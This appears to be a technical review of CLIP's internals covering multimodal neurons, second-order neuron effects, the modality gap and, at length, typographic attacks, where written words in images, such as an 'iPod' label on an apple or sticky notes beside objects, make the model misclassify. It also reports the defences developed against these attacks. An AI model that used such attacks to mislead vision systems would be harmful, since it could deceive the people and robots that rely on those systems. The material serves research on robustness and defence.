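A neuron can also respond to concepts that have little in common except similar spelling. One responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Goh and colleagues suggested that such neurons might be left over from early training, when the model could not yet tell the written words apart, but they did not rule out coincidence.

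### The comparison with human concept cells

The idea of a multimodal neuron comes from neuroscience. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight people with epilepsy whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. The electrodes were in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. In one patient, a neuron fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not for pictures of other people dressed as Catwoman. It also fired for the written words "Halle Berry".

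Responses to names were rare. Of 993 recorded units, some of them groups of cells that the electrode could not separate, 132 responded to at least one picture. Fifty-one responded consistently to different pictures of the same person or thing, and eight units responded selectively to both an individual and the individual's written name. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (2026), Niediek, Reber and colleagues recorded 1,415 units in 17 patients. Of these, 314 responded to exactly one picture, and 86 of the 314 also responded to the matching written name. The two studies chose their pictures and counted responses differently, so their proportions are not directly comparable.

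A single human neuron may represent more than one concept. Some respond to related people, such as Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow, who both acted in the television series *Friends*. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) cites an estimate that each neuron helps represent 50 to 150 people or objects, and treats this as an upper bound. Directly testing whether a neuron represents only one concept would require enormous numbers of pictures, as *Two-population model for MTL neurons* (2014) points out, but a patient typically sees only about 100 in a session. CLIP's neurons are much easier to test because researchers can run millions of images through the network.

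Human concept cells also respond in ways that CLIP's image neurons cannot. They fire for a spoken name and can fire when a person remembers something without seeing it. In an experiment by Niediek and colleagues, patients learned a story built from pictures and then recalled it. Concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more in the five seconds before their preferred picture appeared. Rey and colleagues describe cells that responded to researchers the patient had not known before the experiments. They also describe cells that fired for a briefly shown picture only when the patient recognised it, even though the picture and its duration were the same each time, whereas a trained CLIP neuron always gives the same activation for the same pixels.

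Goh and colleagues warned that the name "concept neurons" might lead people to overinterpret these neurons. They preferred to compare the units to the topic features of word embeddings, which respond to a cluster of related words.

### Concepts without their own neuron

OpenAI reported that, in tests on staff members' own photographs, CLIP could often recognise that a picture was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes even identify the neighbourhood. Yet the team found no "San Francisco" neuron, and the city did not break down neatly into neurons for "California" and "city". They concluded that the information is probably somewhere in the activations, either as a direction that involves many neurons or in some more complicated form.

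Most people whom CLIP recognises also have no neuron of their own. The model represents them with combinations of neurons, often ones for related concepts. Small combinations can carry a lot of information. The team's linear classifier used only about three neurons for each ImageNet class, and its top five answers included the correct class 56.4 percent of the time. This is poor by current standards but far better than chance with 1,000 classes.

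### How a neuron affects the embedding

A neuron's activations show which images switch it on, but not how it changes the embedding. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) measures this change for MLP neurons in CLIP's vision transformers. Each of these neurons adds $p_i w$ to the vector of token *i*, where $p_i$ is the neuron's activation at that token and *w* is a fixed vector learned for that neuron.

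The most obvious measure of a neuron's effect on the embedding is the amount it adds directly to the class token, which becomes the embedding. In CLIP, the direct contributions of the MLP layers are nearly the same for every image, so this measure is not very informative. One can also replace the neuron's activation with its average and see how the embedding changes. This can understate the neuron's role because many neurons encode the same concept and later parts of the network can compensate.

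Gandelsman and colleagues instead followed what a neuron adds to each token through the later attention heads to the class token. They called this its second-order effect. For an image *I* and a neuron in layer *l*, leaving out normalisation steps, it is

$$\phi(I)=\sum_{l'=l+1}^{L}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} p_i(I)\,\alpha_i^{l',h}(I)\;P\,W^{l',h}\,w.$$

Here $\alpha_i^{l',h}$ is the weight that head *h* in layer *l′* gives to token *i* when updating the class token. The head applies the fixed matrix $W^{l',h}$ to each token's representation, and *P* is the projection into the shared space. Only the activations and the attention weights depend on the image. A neuron that is highly active on one patch has little effect if the later heads give that patch little weight.

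In OpenAI's 12-layer ViT-B/32, second-order effects were largest for neurons in layers 8 to 10. Replacing these effects with their averages for all the neurons in layer 9 reduced ImageNet accuracy to 29.6 percent. Replacing the neurons' activations with their averages, which allows later layers to compensate, left accuracy at 52.3 percent.

For any one neuron, the effect was significant on fewer than 2 percent of images. On the other images, the researchers could replace it with its average without much change in accuracy. They also found that a single direction approximates the effect well:

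$$\phi(I)\approx x(I)\,r+b,$$

where *r* and *b* are fixed vectors and only the number *x(I)* changes with the image. Accuracy hardly fell when they used this approximation for every neuron in a layer. For layer 9, the main direction explained 48.2 percent of the variance in the second-order effect, compared with 11.0 percent when they measured the neurons by replacing their activations. About half of the variation therefore lies outside this direction, but it matters little for ImageNet classification.

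Because *r* lies in the shared space, Gandelsman and colleagues could approximate it with a weighted sum of text embeddings. For one neuron, the words with the largest weights included "yacht" and "cabriolet", and the images on which it had the largest effects showed both boats and cars. Many other neurons also combined several concepts, often unrelated.

They then tested whether such combinations could cause mistakes. For a choice between "dog" and "deer", they found words that shared influential neurons with "deer". A language model used these words to write descriptions of scenes with a dog but no deer, and an image generator turned the descriptions into pictures. On average, CLIP misclassified 22.7 out of 100 pictures, compared with 0.3 when the words came from random neurons. For four other pairs of classes, the averages ranged from 5.3 to 8.0.

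These results show that a neuron can activate strongly without having a large effect on the embedding, and that a name based on a few top images can miss other concepts towards which the neuron pushes the embedding. They do not overturn the findings about RN50x4, which is a different kind of network. Its multimodal neurons are in the last convolutional layer, with only the pooling step between them and the embedding, and the blank-image test confirmed the effects of several emotion neurons.

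The second-order measure leaves out neurons that change where later heads attend, as well as interactions between neurons. In a larger model, ViT-L/14, the second-order effects were smaller and spread over more layers, but they were still selective and close to a single direction.

### Evidence from vision transformers and newer encoders

Later work on CLIP's ResNets supports the finding that many neurons respond to specific words. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024) generated labels for 512 neurons in the last layer of the smaller CLIP ResNet-50. An existing labelling tool had described 168 of them only as "text", while the new method often identified the exact word that activated a neuron, or a subject such as video games.

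The evidence for vision transformers is less direct. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) found features in CLIP-trained transformers that group images by meaning more than by appearance, including one that responds to both skulls and tombstones. This link resembles the associations in RN50x4, but it doesn't show that the feature responds to both an object and its written name. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) found that neurons in the early layers of vision transformers mostly encode colours and patterns, while those in late layers encode objects and a wider range of concepts. The multimodal neurons of RN50x4 are also in a late layer.

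Some recent papers use the term "multimodal neuron" differently. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses it for a neuron in a vision-language model that responds to both image tokens and typed text. CLIP's image encoder has no text input, so its neurons can respond only to words that appear in an image.

Single neurons may also be the wrong unit to study in these networks. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) compared neurons with features from sparse autoencoders in three encoders: CLIP, an ordinary vision transformer and DINOv2, which learned from images without captions. Human raters found the features easier to interpret than the neurons across all layers. A newer encoder could therefore represent a spider and its written name along one direction without a "spider" neuron.

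## How writing inside an image overrides what it shows

Words written in an image can change how a CLIP-style model classifies it, even when they have nothing to do with the objects shown. This is called the typographic effect, and using it deliberately is called a typographic attack. The best-known example comes from Goh and colleagues at OpenAI, in their work on multimodal neurons. When they showed CLIP a photo of a Granny Smith apple, it assigned a probability of 85.6 percent to "Granny Smith" and 0.4 percent to "iPod". After they stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on the apple, the probability of "iPod" rose to 99.7 percent and that of "Granny Smith" fell to 0.1 percent.

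### From the label to the final scores

The text embeddings of the classes do not depend on the photograph, so the label can change the result only by changing the image embedding. In the convolutional RN50x4, some filters respond to the apple's shape and colour. Others respond to the strokes on the paper and, in later layers, to whole words. The final attention step weights each position by its content, so the paper can contribute as much to the embedding as the much larger apple.

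In a vision transformer the route is similar. If the label covers 12 of the 196 patches, attention heads can carry information from those 12 patch tokens to the class token. Let $u_k$ be the contributions that add up to the class token's final state $z_L$, *P* the projection into the shared space, and $y_{\text{iPod}}$ and $y_{\text{apple}}$ the text embeddings of the two classes. Leaving out the normalisation step before the projection, the difference between the two similarities is

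$$s(x,y_{\text{iPod}})-s(x,y_{\text{apple}})=\frac{1}{\|Pz_L\|}\sum_k (P u_k)\cdot(y_{\text{iPod}}-y_{\text{apple}}).$$

Each contribution pushes the result towards one class or the other. The result can match the written label even when the apple still contributes, as long as the writing contributes more. Contributions from writing and from objects are added in the same way.

The published probabilities show that a small change in cosine similarity can reverse a confident answer. At temperature 0.01, the difference between two cosine similarities is 0.01 times the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. "Granny Smith" was ahead of "iPod" by about 0.054 before the label was added and behind it by about 0.069 afterward, so the label shifted the difference by roughly 0.12.

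Handwritten labels worked better on some objects than on others. To measure success rates, Goh and colleagues wrote a program that added printed text to ImageNet photographs. They looked for effective texts by searching through short class names and by finding neurons, such as the finance neuron, that respond to particular strings. The most effective text they found covered about 7 percent of the pixels and made the model choose the intended wrong class for 97 percent of the photographs.

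### The SCAM photographs

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in 99 CLIP-style models, using everyday photographs, in *SCAM*. Nine people used nine different smartphones to photograph objects in homes, in shops and on streets. Beside each object they placed a sticky note with an unrelated English word or short phrase handwritten on it, such as "taxi" beside a clock. The collection has 1,162 photographs, with 660 different objects and 206 different words.

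Each photograph has two edited copies for comparison. One covers the writing with a patch in the colour of the note, and the other shows the same word on the note in a computer font. The model has to choose between the object's name and the word on the note, so random guessing would be right half the time. The table gives accuracy in percent for six of the models. LAION-2B is a public collection of about 2 billion web images with captions, and WebLI is a private collection at Google.

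| Image encoder | Training data | Writing covered | Handwritten word | Printed word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | OpenAI's | 97.8 | 36.6 | 22.4 |
| ViT-L/14, 336-pixel images | OpenAI's | 99.2 | 33.9 | 26.4 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 98.5 | 74.7 | 56.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 98.7 | 69.2 | 52.3 |
| ViT-g/14 | LAION-2B | 99.1 | 61.9 | 47.0 |
| ViT-B/16, SigLIP | WebLI | 99.2 | 81.4 | 75.5 |

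Handwriting lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points across the 99 models, and printed words lowered it by 36. OpenAI's original models did much worse than average. The ViT-L/14 in the table chose the word on the note for about two thirds of the photographs. Larger notes caused more errors, but a model's parameter count had no clear relation to how much accuracy it lost.

Printed words are a reasonable substitute for handwriting in experiments, though their effect is somewhat stronger. Among models that scored above 90 percent with the writing covered, the handwritten word fooled the average model on 359 photographs, and the printed word also fooled it on 341 of these. This matters because researchers can add printed words to any image collection automatically, and most experiments on the causes of the effect use such images.

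The type of encoder makes some difference. OpenAI's vision transformers averaged 43.6 percent on the handwritten photographs, and its ResNets averaged 35.8 percent. Among other models, all trained on the same captions, SigLIP models reached 75.8 percent and CLIP models 69.0 percent. Encoders that cut the image into smaller patches tended to make more errors, perhaps because they can resolve finer letters. This evidence is weaker because patch size and network size mostly changed together. The cleanest comparison is between two "Base" encoders trained on LAION-2B, which scored 74.7 percent with 32-pixel patches and 69.2 percent with 16-pixel patches. But ViT-bigG/14, the largest encoder compared, scored 70.9 percent with 14-pixel patches.

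Training data had a larger effect. Westerhoff and colleagues compared ten models with the same ViT-B/16 encoder, and accuracy on the handwritten photographs ranged from 68.4 to 91.8 percent. A model trained on an unfiltered web collection called CommonPool reached 88.7 percent. Another model, trained only on CommonPool image-text pairs to which OpenAI's ViT-L/14 had given a high similarity score, reached 71.2 percent. ViT-L/14 itself reached only 40.1 percent, so Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that using it as a filter passes its weakness on to new models.

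Writing can also mislead systems that use CLIP for more than classification. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) report that stickers with the name of the requested object misled a CLIP-guided robot in a simulated home in 67.8 percent of 59 episodes.

### Captions that copy visible words

In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023), Lin, He and colleagues measured how often the captions of web images repeat words visible in the images. They call these "parrot captions". They ran a text-recognition program on nearly 2 billion images from LAION-2B and compared the words it found with the captions. The program found text in 54.6 percent of the images. In about a third of all image-caption pairs, the caption shared at least one word with the text in the image. Overall, 15 percent of caption words were visible in the image, or 30 percent when they allowed for small recognition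 errors.

In a product photo, a book cover or a poster, the written words are often the best clue to the caption. The loss therefore rewards a high similarity between an image containing the word "iPod" and a caption about iPods, as it does with the picture of the word "spider". Photographs of an apple labeled with the wrong product name are presumably very rare, so training provides few examples that would teach a model to ignore the word.

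CLIP has also helped to select such data. LAION-2B's creators used OpenAI's CLIP to discard pairs with a similarity below 0.28. Lin and colleagues tested how much visible text raises this score by erasing text from images and filling the gaps from the surrounding pixels. The average similarity fell to 0.299 when they erased only the words that also appear in the caption, compared with 0.334 when they erased similar areas at unrelated positions. At CLIP's temperature, that difference of 0.035 multiplies a caption's odds against any other caption by about 33. But erasing the text raised the similarity for some images, so visible text does not always help a pair pass the filter.

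Captions that copy text from the image also occur in data collected without CLIP. In Conceptual 12M, which Google built using fixed rules, 37 percent of images contained text and 6 percent of caption words were visible in the image. Such copying is thus common on the web, and filtering with CLIP probably increases it.

### Training with and without copied words

To test what models learn from these pairs, Lin and colleagues trained small CLIP-style models on different parts of LAION-2B. With a ResNet-50 image encoder and 12 million training pairs, a model reached 36.0 percent zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet when the pairs were sampled at random, 40.9 percent when none of the images contained text, and 12.9 percent when all of them did.

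The fall could come from the text in the images or from captions that copy it. A second set of experiments separated these explanations, using 3 million pairs in which every image contained text. When the captions shared no words with the images, ImageNet accuracy was 19.3 percent, close to the 20.4 percent from a random sample of the same size. Accuracy was 3.1 percent when at least 30 percent of each caption's words were visible in the image, and 1.2 percent when all of them were. Captions that copy text therefore harm ordinary recognition much more than text in the images does. Captions with more copied words were also shorter on average, which gave the models less to learn from and may explain part of the fall.

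Models trained on images with text became better at matching a picture of a word to the same typed word, so copied words are useful training data for any task that requires this ability. Lin and colleagues also trained BLIP, a model that can answer questions about images, on 3 million pairs whose images had no text, 3 million chosen at random, and 3 million whose images all had text. On questions about text in images, it answered 13.7, 15.4 and 19.1 percent correctly, in that order. On general questions about images, the scores fell in the same order, from 71.2 to 71.1 to 68.9 percent.

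They then trained a larger CLIP-style model on 107 million pairs, excluding all images with detected text. In this model, pictures of single words had an average similarity of 0.163 to the matching typed words, compared with 0.317 in OpenAI's CLIP. Its ImageNet accuracy was 52.6 percent, below CLIP's 63.3 percent, but CLIP was trained on about four times as many pairs.

A lower similarity to typed words does not guarantee that a model will resist typographic attacks. The contrastive loss does not fix the overall level of similarities, so raw values from two models are hard to compare. Lin and colleagues report a similarity of 0.338 for a model trained on the unfiltered CommonPool data, higher than CLIP's, yet the CommonPool model in the SCAM comparison was far more resistant than CLIP. That model was also weaker at ordinary recognition, scoring 45.9 percent on ImageNet. Some of its resistance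 may therefore come from training that weakened all kinds of recognition, including recognition of writing.

Removing every image with text also discards many useful pictures. For example, the caption of a café photograph may mention both the name above the door and the tables outside. *T-MARS* (2023) instead hides the text in each image, measures the similarity between the rest of the image and the caption, and keeps the highest-scoring half of the pairs. This would probably keep the café photograph and remove images that match their captions only through the writing.

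T-MARS was compared with a simpler filter, which removes pairs whose caption matches the text in the image and kept 86.4 percent of the data. With a starting pool of 32 million pairs, one type of encoder reached 26.7 percent accuracy on ImageNet with T-MARS and 23.8 percent with the simpler filter, while a second type reached 18.8 and 16.0 percent. The advantage was smaller with smaller pools. Because these results concern ordinary images, they are better evidence that copied captions waste training data than that a filter prevents typographic attacks.

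### Whether the class descriptions are at fault

One could argue that the error with the labelled apple comes from the user's choice of descriptions, not from CLIP. The word "iPod" is in the picture, and a web caption might well mention it. None of the class names the user offered described an apple with a label, and CLIP picked the one most likely to appear in a caption.

Goh and colleagues found evidence for part of this argument when they trained a linear classifier on CLIP's image features, without using text descriptions. Handwritten labels that fooled zero-shot classification did not fool this classifier, so CLIP's features must have kept enough information to identify the object.

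More direct evidence comes from Defense-Prefix (Azuma and Matsui, 2023), a method that places a learned vector before each class name in the text encoder and leaves the image encoder unchanged. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, tested it on five encoders and four collections of images with misleading text. It raised average accuracy from 55.1 to 63.6 percent on the collection where it helped least, and from 45.6 to 67.8 percent where it helped most. Between 30 and 36 percent of answers were still wrong, although some of these errors would occur without misleading text.

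Ordinary changes of wording help less. The SCAM results already use Radford and colleagues' templates, such as "a photo of a taxi", instead of single words. These templates describe what the photograph shows, so "a photo of a taxi" does not fit a picture of a clock beside a note reading "taxi", but accuracy still fell by 26 points.

Goh and colleagues tried an even more explicit description in a version of the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word such as "green" printed in red. Each class description named a different ink colour, in the form "my favorite word, written in the color red". Even so, when the word and its ink disagreed, the model failed the task and chose the colour that the word named.

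The objection is therefore right about the training objective, but better descriptions would not necessarily solve the problem. SCAM did not include descriptions that mention both the object and the writing, such as "a clock next to a note with the word taxi". These might well score highest, but to supply one, a user would have to know the word before classifying the image. Changing the image encoder without changing the class descriptions also corrects many of the errors, so the image embedding is at least partly responsible.

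### Separating spelling from visual content

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) asked in *Disentangling Visual and Written Concepts in CLIP* whether the encoder's representation of written words can be separated from the rest of the embedding. They found that CLIP matches pictures of words with photographs of the scenes the words describe, which suggests that spelling and meaning are mixed together. CLIP could also match pictures of nonsense words to the same letters typed as text. Nonsense words have no meaning, so the model must also represent spelling separately from meaning.

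They then looked for a subspace that holds this information. A subspace is a set of directions within the shared space, just as a flat sheet of paper is a set of directions within a room. To project an embedding onto a subspace, one keeps the part that lies along its directions and discards everything else. If the rows of a matrix *W* are perpendicular vectors of length one, the similarity between an image embedding *x* and a text embedding *y* after projection is

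$$s_W(x,y)=\frac{(Wx)\cdot(Wy)}{\|Wx\|\,\|Wy\|}.$$

Materzyńska and colleagues left CLIP unchanged and trained only the matrix *W*. They used ordinary images, copies with a random word written on them, and the typed names of both the object and the word. To remove spelling, they trained *W* to strengthen the match between the altered image and the object's name and weaken its match with the written word. To isolate spelling, they did the opposite. An extra penalty kept the rows of *W* close to perpendicular so that the matrix would select directions without distorting the space arbitrarily.

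As intended, one projection lost much of CLIP's ability to match written words while keeping visual content, and the other kept mainly spelling. CLIP-guided image generators often draw the letters of a prompt into the picture. When the team used the projected embeddings to guide a generator, this happened less with the projection that removes spelling.

For the apple, such a projection would reduce the part of the embedding that represents the letters "iPod" and leave the part that represents the fruit. The method shows that spelling and visual content are largely separable in the finished embedding, but it does not identify which parts of the network put the spelling there.

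### The attention heads that carry text

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, traced the processing of text in images to particular attention heads in vision transformers. They printed the name of a wrong class at a random position on each image in ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. After every layer, they trained two linear classifiers on the class token, one to identify the object and the other to identify the printed word.

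Information about the object built up gradually across layers, while information about the word was low in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half of the network. By the last layer, the classifier could identify the printed word more than 99 percent of the time in every model. The increases came after attention steps, whereas the MLPs tended to make both kinds of information harder to extract. Hufe and colleagues therefore looked for the source among the attention heads.

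They scored each head by how much attention it gives to text. For this they took 10,000 photographs with little writing in them and added text in the two lowest rows of patches, so that they knew exactly where it was. Let $A_{h,t}(x)$ be the weight that head *h* gives to patch *t* when it updates the class token for image *x*. The score is

$$T_h=\sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{text}}A_{h,t}(x)}{\sum_{\text{all }t}A_{h,t}(x)}.$$

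Each term is the share of the head's attention to the patches that falls on the text. The text covers two of the 14 rows of patches, so a head that spreads its attention evenly would give it a share of one seventh. Most heads had unremarkable scores, but a few scored more than two standard deviations above the mean. These were all in the second half of the network, and information about the word rose sharply only after the layers that contain them.

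A high score alone does not prove that a head causes the typographic effect. The added text was always at the bottom, so a head that favours the bottom of an image would also score highly. The next step therefore tests the heads by switching them off one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring. A head stays off only if this improves accuracy on images with misleading words. The search ends when accuracy on ordinary images has fallen by one percentage point or when ten heads in a row have brought no improvement.

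Switching off a head here means setting what it adds to the class token to zero, while the patch tokens still receive its output. In the sum for the apple, this removes those heads' terms that push the class token towards "iPod", while the terms from the other heads remain.

Hufe and colleagues also varied the strength of these heads instead of removing them. The class token divides its attention between itself and the patches. They fixed the share it gives to itself at a value α and scaled the weights on the patches to add up to 1 − α. Misleading words had less influence as α rose and more as it fell, which is good evidence that the heads carry text from the patches to the class token. Even without this change, the highest-scoring head in the smallest model gives more weight to the patches when an image contains text, including the watermarks and copyright notices in some unaltered ImageNet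 photographs.

### Accuracy gained and reading lost

The table shows results for five encoders trained on LAION-2B, from smallest to largest. The last column gives accuracy on a separate test in which the model must choose, from a short list, the word that appears in an image. All values are percentages, measured before and after switching off the heads.

| Encoder | Heads switched off | Misleading word added | Ordinary images | Recognising words |
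|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9 → 66.8 | 74.4 → 75.0 | 55.5 → 25.0 |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9 → 72.2 | 79.8 → 79.5 | 65.8 → 35.5 |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1 → 75.3 | 83.7 → 83.4 | 63.5 → 51.3 |
| ViT-g | 29 of 480 | 46.7 → 68.8 | 83.2 → 82.6 | 65.1 → 51.4 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9 → 78.6 | 85.1 → 84.7 | 74.8 → 54.5 |

The models regained between 60 and 73 percent of the accuracy they had lost to the misleading words. On ordinary images, accuracy fell by less than one point on ImageNet-100, although ViT-L lost 1.7 points on a test with aircraft types. On RTA-100, a collection of 1,000 images with misleading notes, accuracy rose by 11.9 to 16.6 points.

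Switching off these heads makes the models worse at reading words, as the last column shows. They lost between 12 and 31 points with short lists of candidate words, and between 9 and 20 with longer lists. A model with the heads switched off is therefore a poor choice for searching scanned documents or finding products by the name on the package, but it may suit a task where writing should never affect the answer. In a model for diagnosing skin lesions, for instance, added text lowered accuracy on one melanoma test from 84.1 to 62.1 percent, and switching off the heads raised it to 81.4 percent.

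A much simpler defence worked better than Dyslexify on the images with clearly printed words added. Hufe and colleagues ran a text detector on each image and blurred the regions it found. Accuracy on the images with added words then ranged from 68.5 to 80.8 percent across the five encoders, higher than with Dyslexify on each one, and accuracy on ordinary images changed by less than 0.3 points. However, the detector must process every new image, while Dyslexify's search for heads is needed only once per model. Blurring also doesn't help explain how the encoder works.

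### Finding the heads without labelled attacks

Dyslexify needs labelled images and examples of misleading text to decide which heads to switch off. Liu and colleagues developed a method that can find these heads using unlabelled images. They also point out that a head may attend strongly to text without passing on information about the letters, so they examined each head's output.

They trained a transcoder, a network related to a sparse autoencoder, for each attention layer in the last fifth of the encoder. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds its input from a few active features, whereas a transcoder uses its features to predict the output of the whole attention layer. The transcoder allows 128 features to be active at a time. It has a separate set of features for each head, so each feature belongs to one head, which would not be true if the network processed all the heads together.

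For each feature, Liu and colleagues collected the images that activate it most and calculated a Clarity Score, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of all pairs of these images. A feature for Siamese cats has a high score because its images are all alike, while a feature for written text has a low score because it responds to book covers, shop signs, watermarks and product labels that otherwise have little in common. A head's score is the average of its features' scores. The method classifies a head as carrying text if its score is more than one standard deviation below the mean for its layer.

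A second score measures more directly how much text contributes to a feature. Liu and colleagues shrank unlabelled images slightly and printed text in the border. Let $a_t$ be a head's attention weight for token *t*, and $g_t$ how strongly the information from that token matches the feature. The feature's activation is then $b=\sum_t a_t g_t$. If $s_t$ is the attention score before the softmax, its effect on the activation is

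$$\frac{\partial b}{\partial s_t}=a_t\,(g_t-b).$$

This value is positive if the token supports the feature more than the weighted average does. The normalised Text Attribution Score averages the positive values over the text patches, then divides that average by the sum of itself and the average for all other patches. A score near 1 means the feature depends mainly on text. This version still needs some labelled attacks, because its threshold comes from tests on a small set of images with misleading text.

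Liu and colleagues suppressed the heads they found by setting α to 1, which makes the class token attend only to itself in those heads. The table compares accuracy in percent, averaged over five encoders. "Sticky notes" are the photographs by Materzyńska and colleagues, which show misleading words on notes. PAINT is another small set of such photographs. "Edited scenes" are ImageNet-100 images to which an image generator added writing on neon signs, billboards and other objects.

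| Method | Ordinary images | RTA-100 | Sticky notes | PAINT | Edited scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Clarity Score | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| Text Attribution Score | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |

The largest gain was 46.9 points, for ViT-H/14 on the sticky notes. The choice of heads matters. Suppressing the heads with low Clarity Scores raised average accuracy on images with added text by 12.8 to 23.3 points. When Liu and colleagues instead suppressed the same number of random heads from the late layers, accuracy changed by −5.1 to +7.9 points, depending on the encoder. For the largest encoder, though, the best of twenty random choices came within 0.2 points of the selected heads.

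That encoder, ViT-bigG/14, lost 3.3 points on ordinary images with the Clarity Score, more than the average. Liu and colleagues reduced the loss to 0.4 points by suppressing a head only when its contribution to the class token was unusually large compared with its contributions on images without text. With this change, accuracy averaged over the five encoders was 81.4 percent on ordinary images and 76.8 percent on the sticky notes. They used attacked images to set the threshold for an unusually large contribution, so this version also needs some labelled attacks.

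The typographic effect also weakens the Clarity Score, which relies on CLIP embeddings that place images with the same written word close together. If the images used for scoring contain only a few different words, those behind a text feature can have similar embeddings, and the score no longer identifies it as a text feature. In a test with only five words, the rank correlation between the scores of ViT-B/16's heads and the measured effects of suppressing them fell from 0.61 to 0.17, and for ViT-H/14 it fell from 0.28 to zero. Replacing CLIP's embeddings with those of DINOv2, which was trained without captions, largely solved the problem.

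It is also unclear how much these heads have to do with reading. When Liu and colleagues replaced the words in the borders with scrambled letter shapes, the Text Attribution Score ranked the heads of ViT-B/16 in almost the same order (the correlation was 0.98, compared with 0.79 for ViT-H/14). The heads seem to respond to anything that looks like writing. In ViT-B/16, even a plain border gave a fairly similar ranking, so some of the selected heads may respond to the edges of an image in general.

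Liu and colleagues did not measure how well their models recognise words after the change, but they expect a loss. The results from Dyslexify make a substantial loss likely, since both methods block the class token's access to text in the image. Suppressing heads only when they respond strongly would not avoid this loss, because they respond strongly to images full of writing.

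## How image and text vectors are separated in the shared space

Image and text embeddings lie in different regions of the shared space. Liang and colleagues found this modality gap in models that match text with photographs, videos or medical images, and in a model for amino-acid sequences.

### The gap vector

Liang and colleagues measured the gap on 5,000 image-caption pairs from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions written by people. They averaged the image embeddings $x_i$ and the text embeddings $y_i$, and subtracted one mean from the other:

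$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i.$$

For CLIP, this gap vector has a length of 0.82. Some papers, including *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026), report the squared length instead, which is 0.67 for CLIP.

The length of the gap also depends on which images and texts are averaged. In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) measured a model trained on the largest version of the CommonPool web collection. Its gap was 0.875 on COCO and 0.961 on ImageNet, where the texts are short descriptions made from class names.

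### What a gap of 0.82 says about similarities

For two vectors of length one, squared distance and cosine similarity are linked by

$$\|x-y\|^2=2\,(1-x\cdot y).$$

If every image embedding equaled its caption's embedding plus the same vector of length 0.82, the cosine similarity of every matched pair would be 1 − 0.82²/2, or about 0.66. On a globe, the images would lie on the circle of latitude 24 degrees north, and each caption would lie at the same longitude as its image, at 24 degrees south.

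The table compares this value with averages for OpenAI's CLIP.

| Pair | Average cosine similarity | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Image and its caption, if only a constant vector separated them | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Two different captions | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| Two different images | 0.47 | 1.06 |
| Image and its caption, measured on web data | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Image and another image's caption | 0.15 | 1.69 |

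Liang and colleagues measured the similarities between captions and between images on COCO. The value for mismatched pairs follows from their figures. The average similarity within a large group of unit vectors is almost exactly the squared length of the group's mean, so the average similarity between the two groups is

$$\mu_x\cdot\mu_y=\tfrac12\left(\|\mu_x\|^2+\|\mu_y\|^2-\|\Delta\|^2\right)=\tfrac12\,(0.47+0.51-0.67)\approx 0.15,$$

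where $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ are the mean image and text embeddings.

Lin and colleagues measured the 0.33 figure for matched pairs after erasing unrelated areas of the images. Their pairs came from LAION-2B, not COCO, and had all passed a CLIP similarity filter, so unfiltered web pairs would probably average less. The comparison is therefore rough, but the difference between 0.33 and 0.66 is too large for the choice of data to explain.

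A constant vector thus explains only part of the distance between an image and its caption. For any set of pairs, the average squared distance splits exactly into two terms:

$$\frac1n\sum_i\|x_i-y_i\|^2=\|\Delta\|^2+\frac1n\sum_i\|(x_i-y_i)-\Delta\|^2.$$

If COCO pairs also have an average similarity of 0.33, the left side is 1.33 and the gap vector contributes 0.67, or half. The other half varies from pair to pair, so moving all the captions by the same amount could not remove it.

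On average, an image is also less similar to its own caption (0.33) than to an unrelated image (0.47). This does not increase the contrastive loss, which compares an image only with captions. A matched caption is 0.18 more similar to the image than the average mismatched one, and at a temperature of 0.01 this difference multiplies its odds by about 65 million. In a database that holds both images and texts, however, a caption used as a search query would tend to return unrelated captions before the photograph it describes.

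### What each measure misses

The length of the gap vector does not reflect how widely the embeddings are spread. Schrodi and colleagues point out that two models can have gap vectors of the same length even if one uses the whole sphere and the other only a small part of it. The separation is then much more pronounced in the second model. The length also does not depend on which caption belongs to which image. If images and captions filled the same region but every caption lay far from its image, the means could coincide and the gap would be zero. A few coordinates where the means differ greatly can also account for most of the length.

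Schrodi and colleagues therefore proposed the Relative Modality Gap (RMG). Let $D_{\text{pair}}$ be the average distance between an image and its caption, and let $D_{\text{within}}$ be the average distance between two items of the same kind, over both images and texts. Distance here means $(1-\cos)/2$, which runs from 0 to 1. Then

$$\text{RMG}=\frac{D_{\text{pair}}}{D_{\text{within}}+D_{\text{pair}}}.$$

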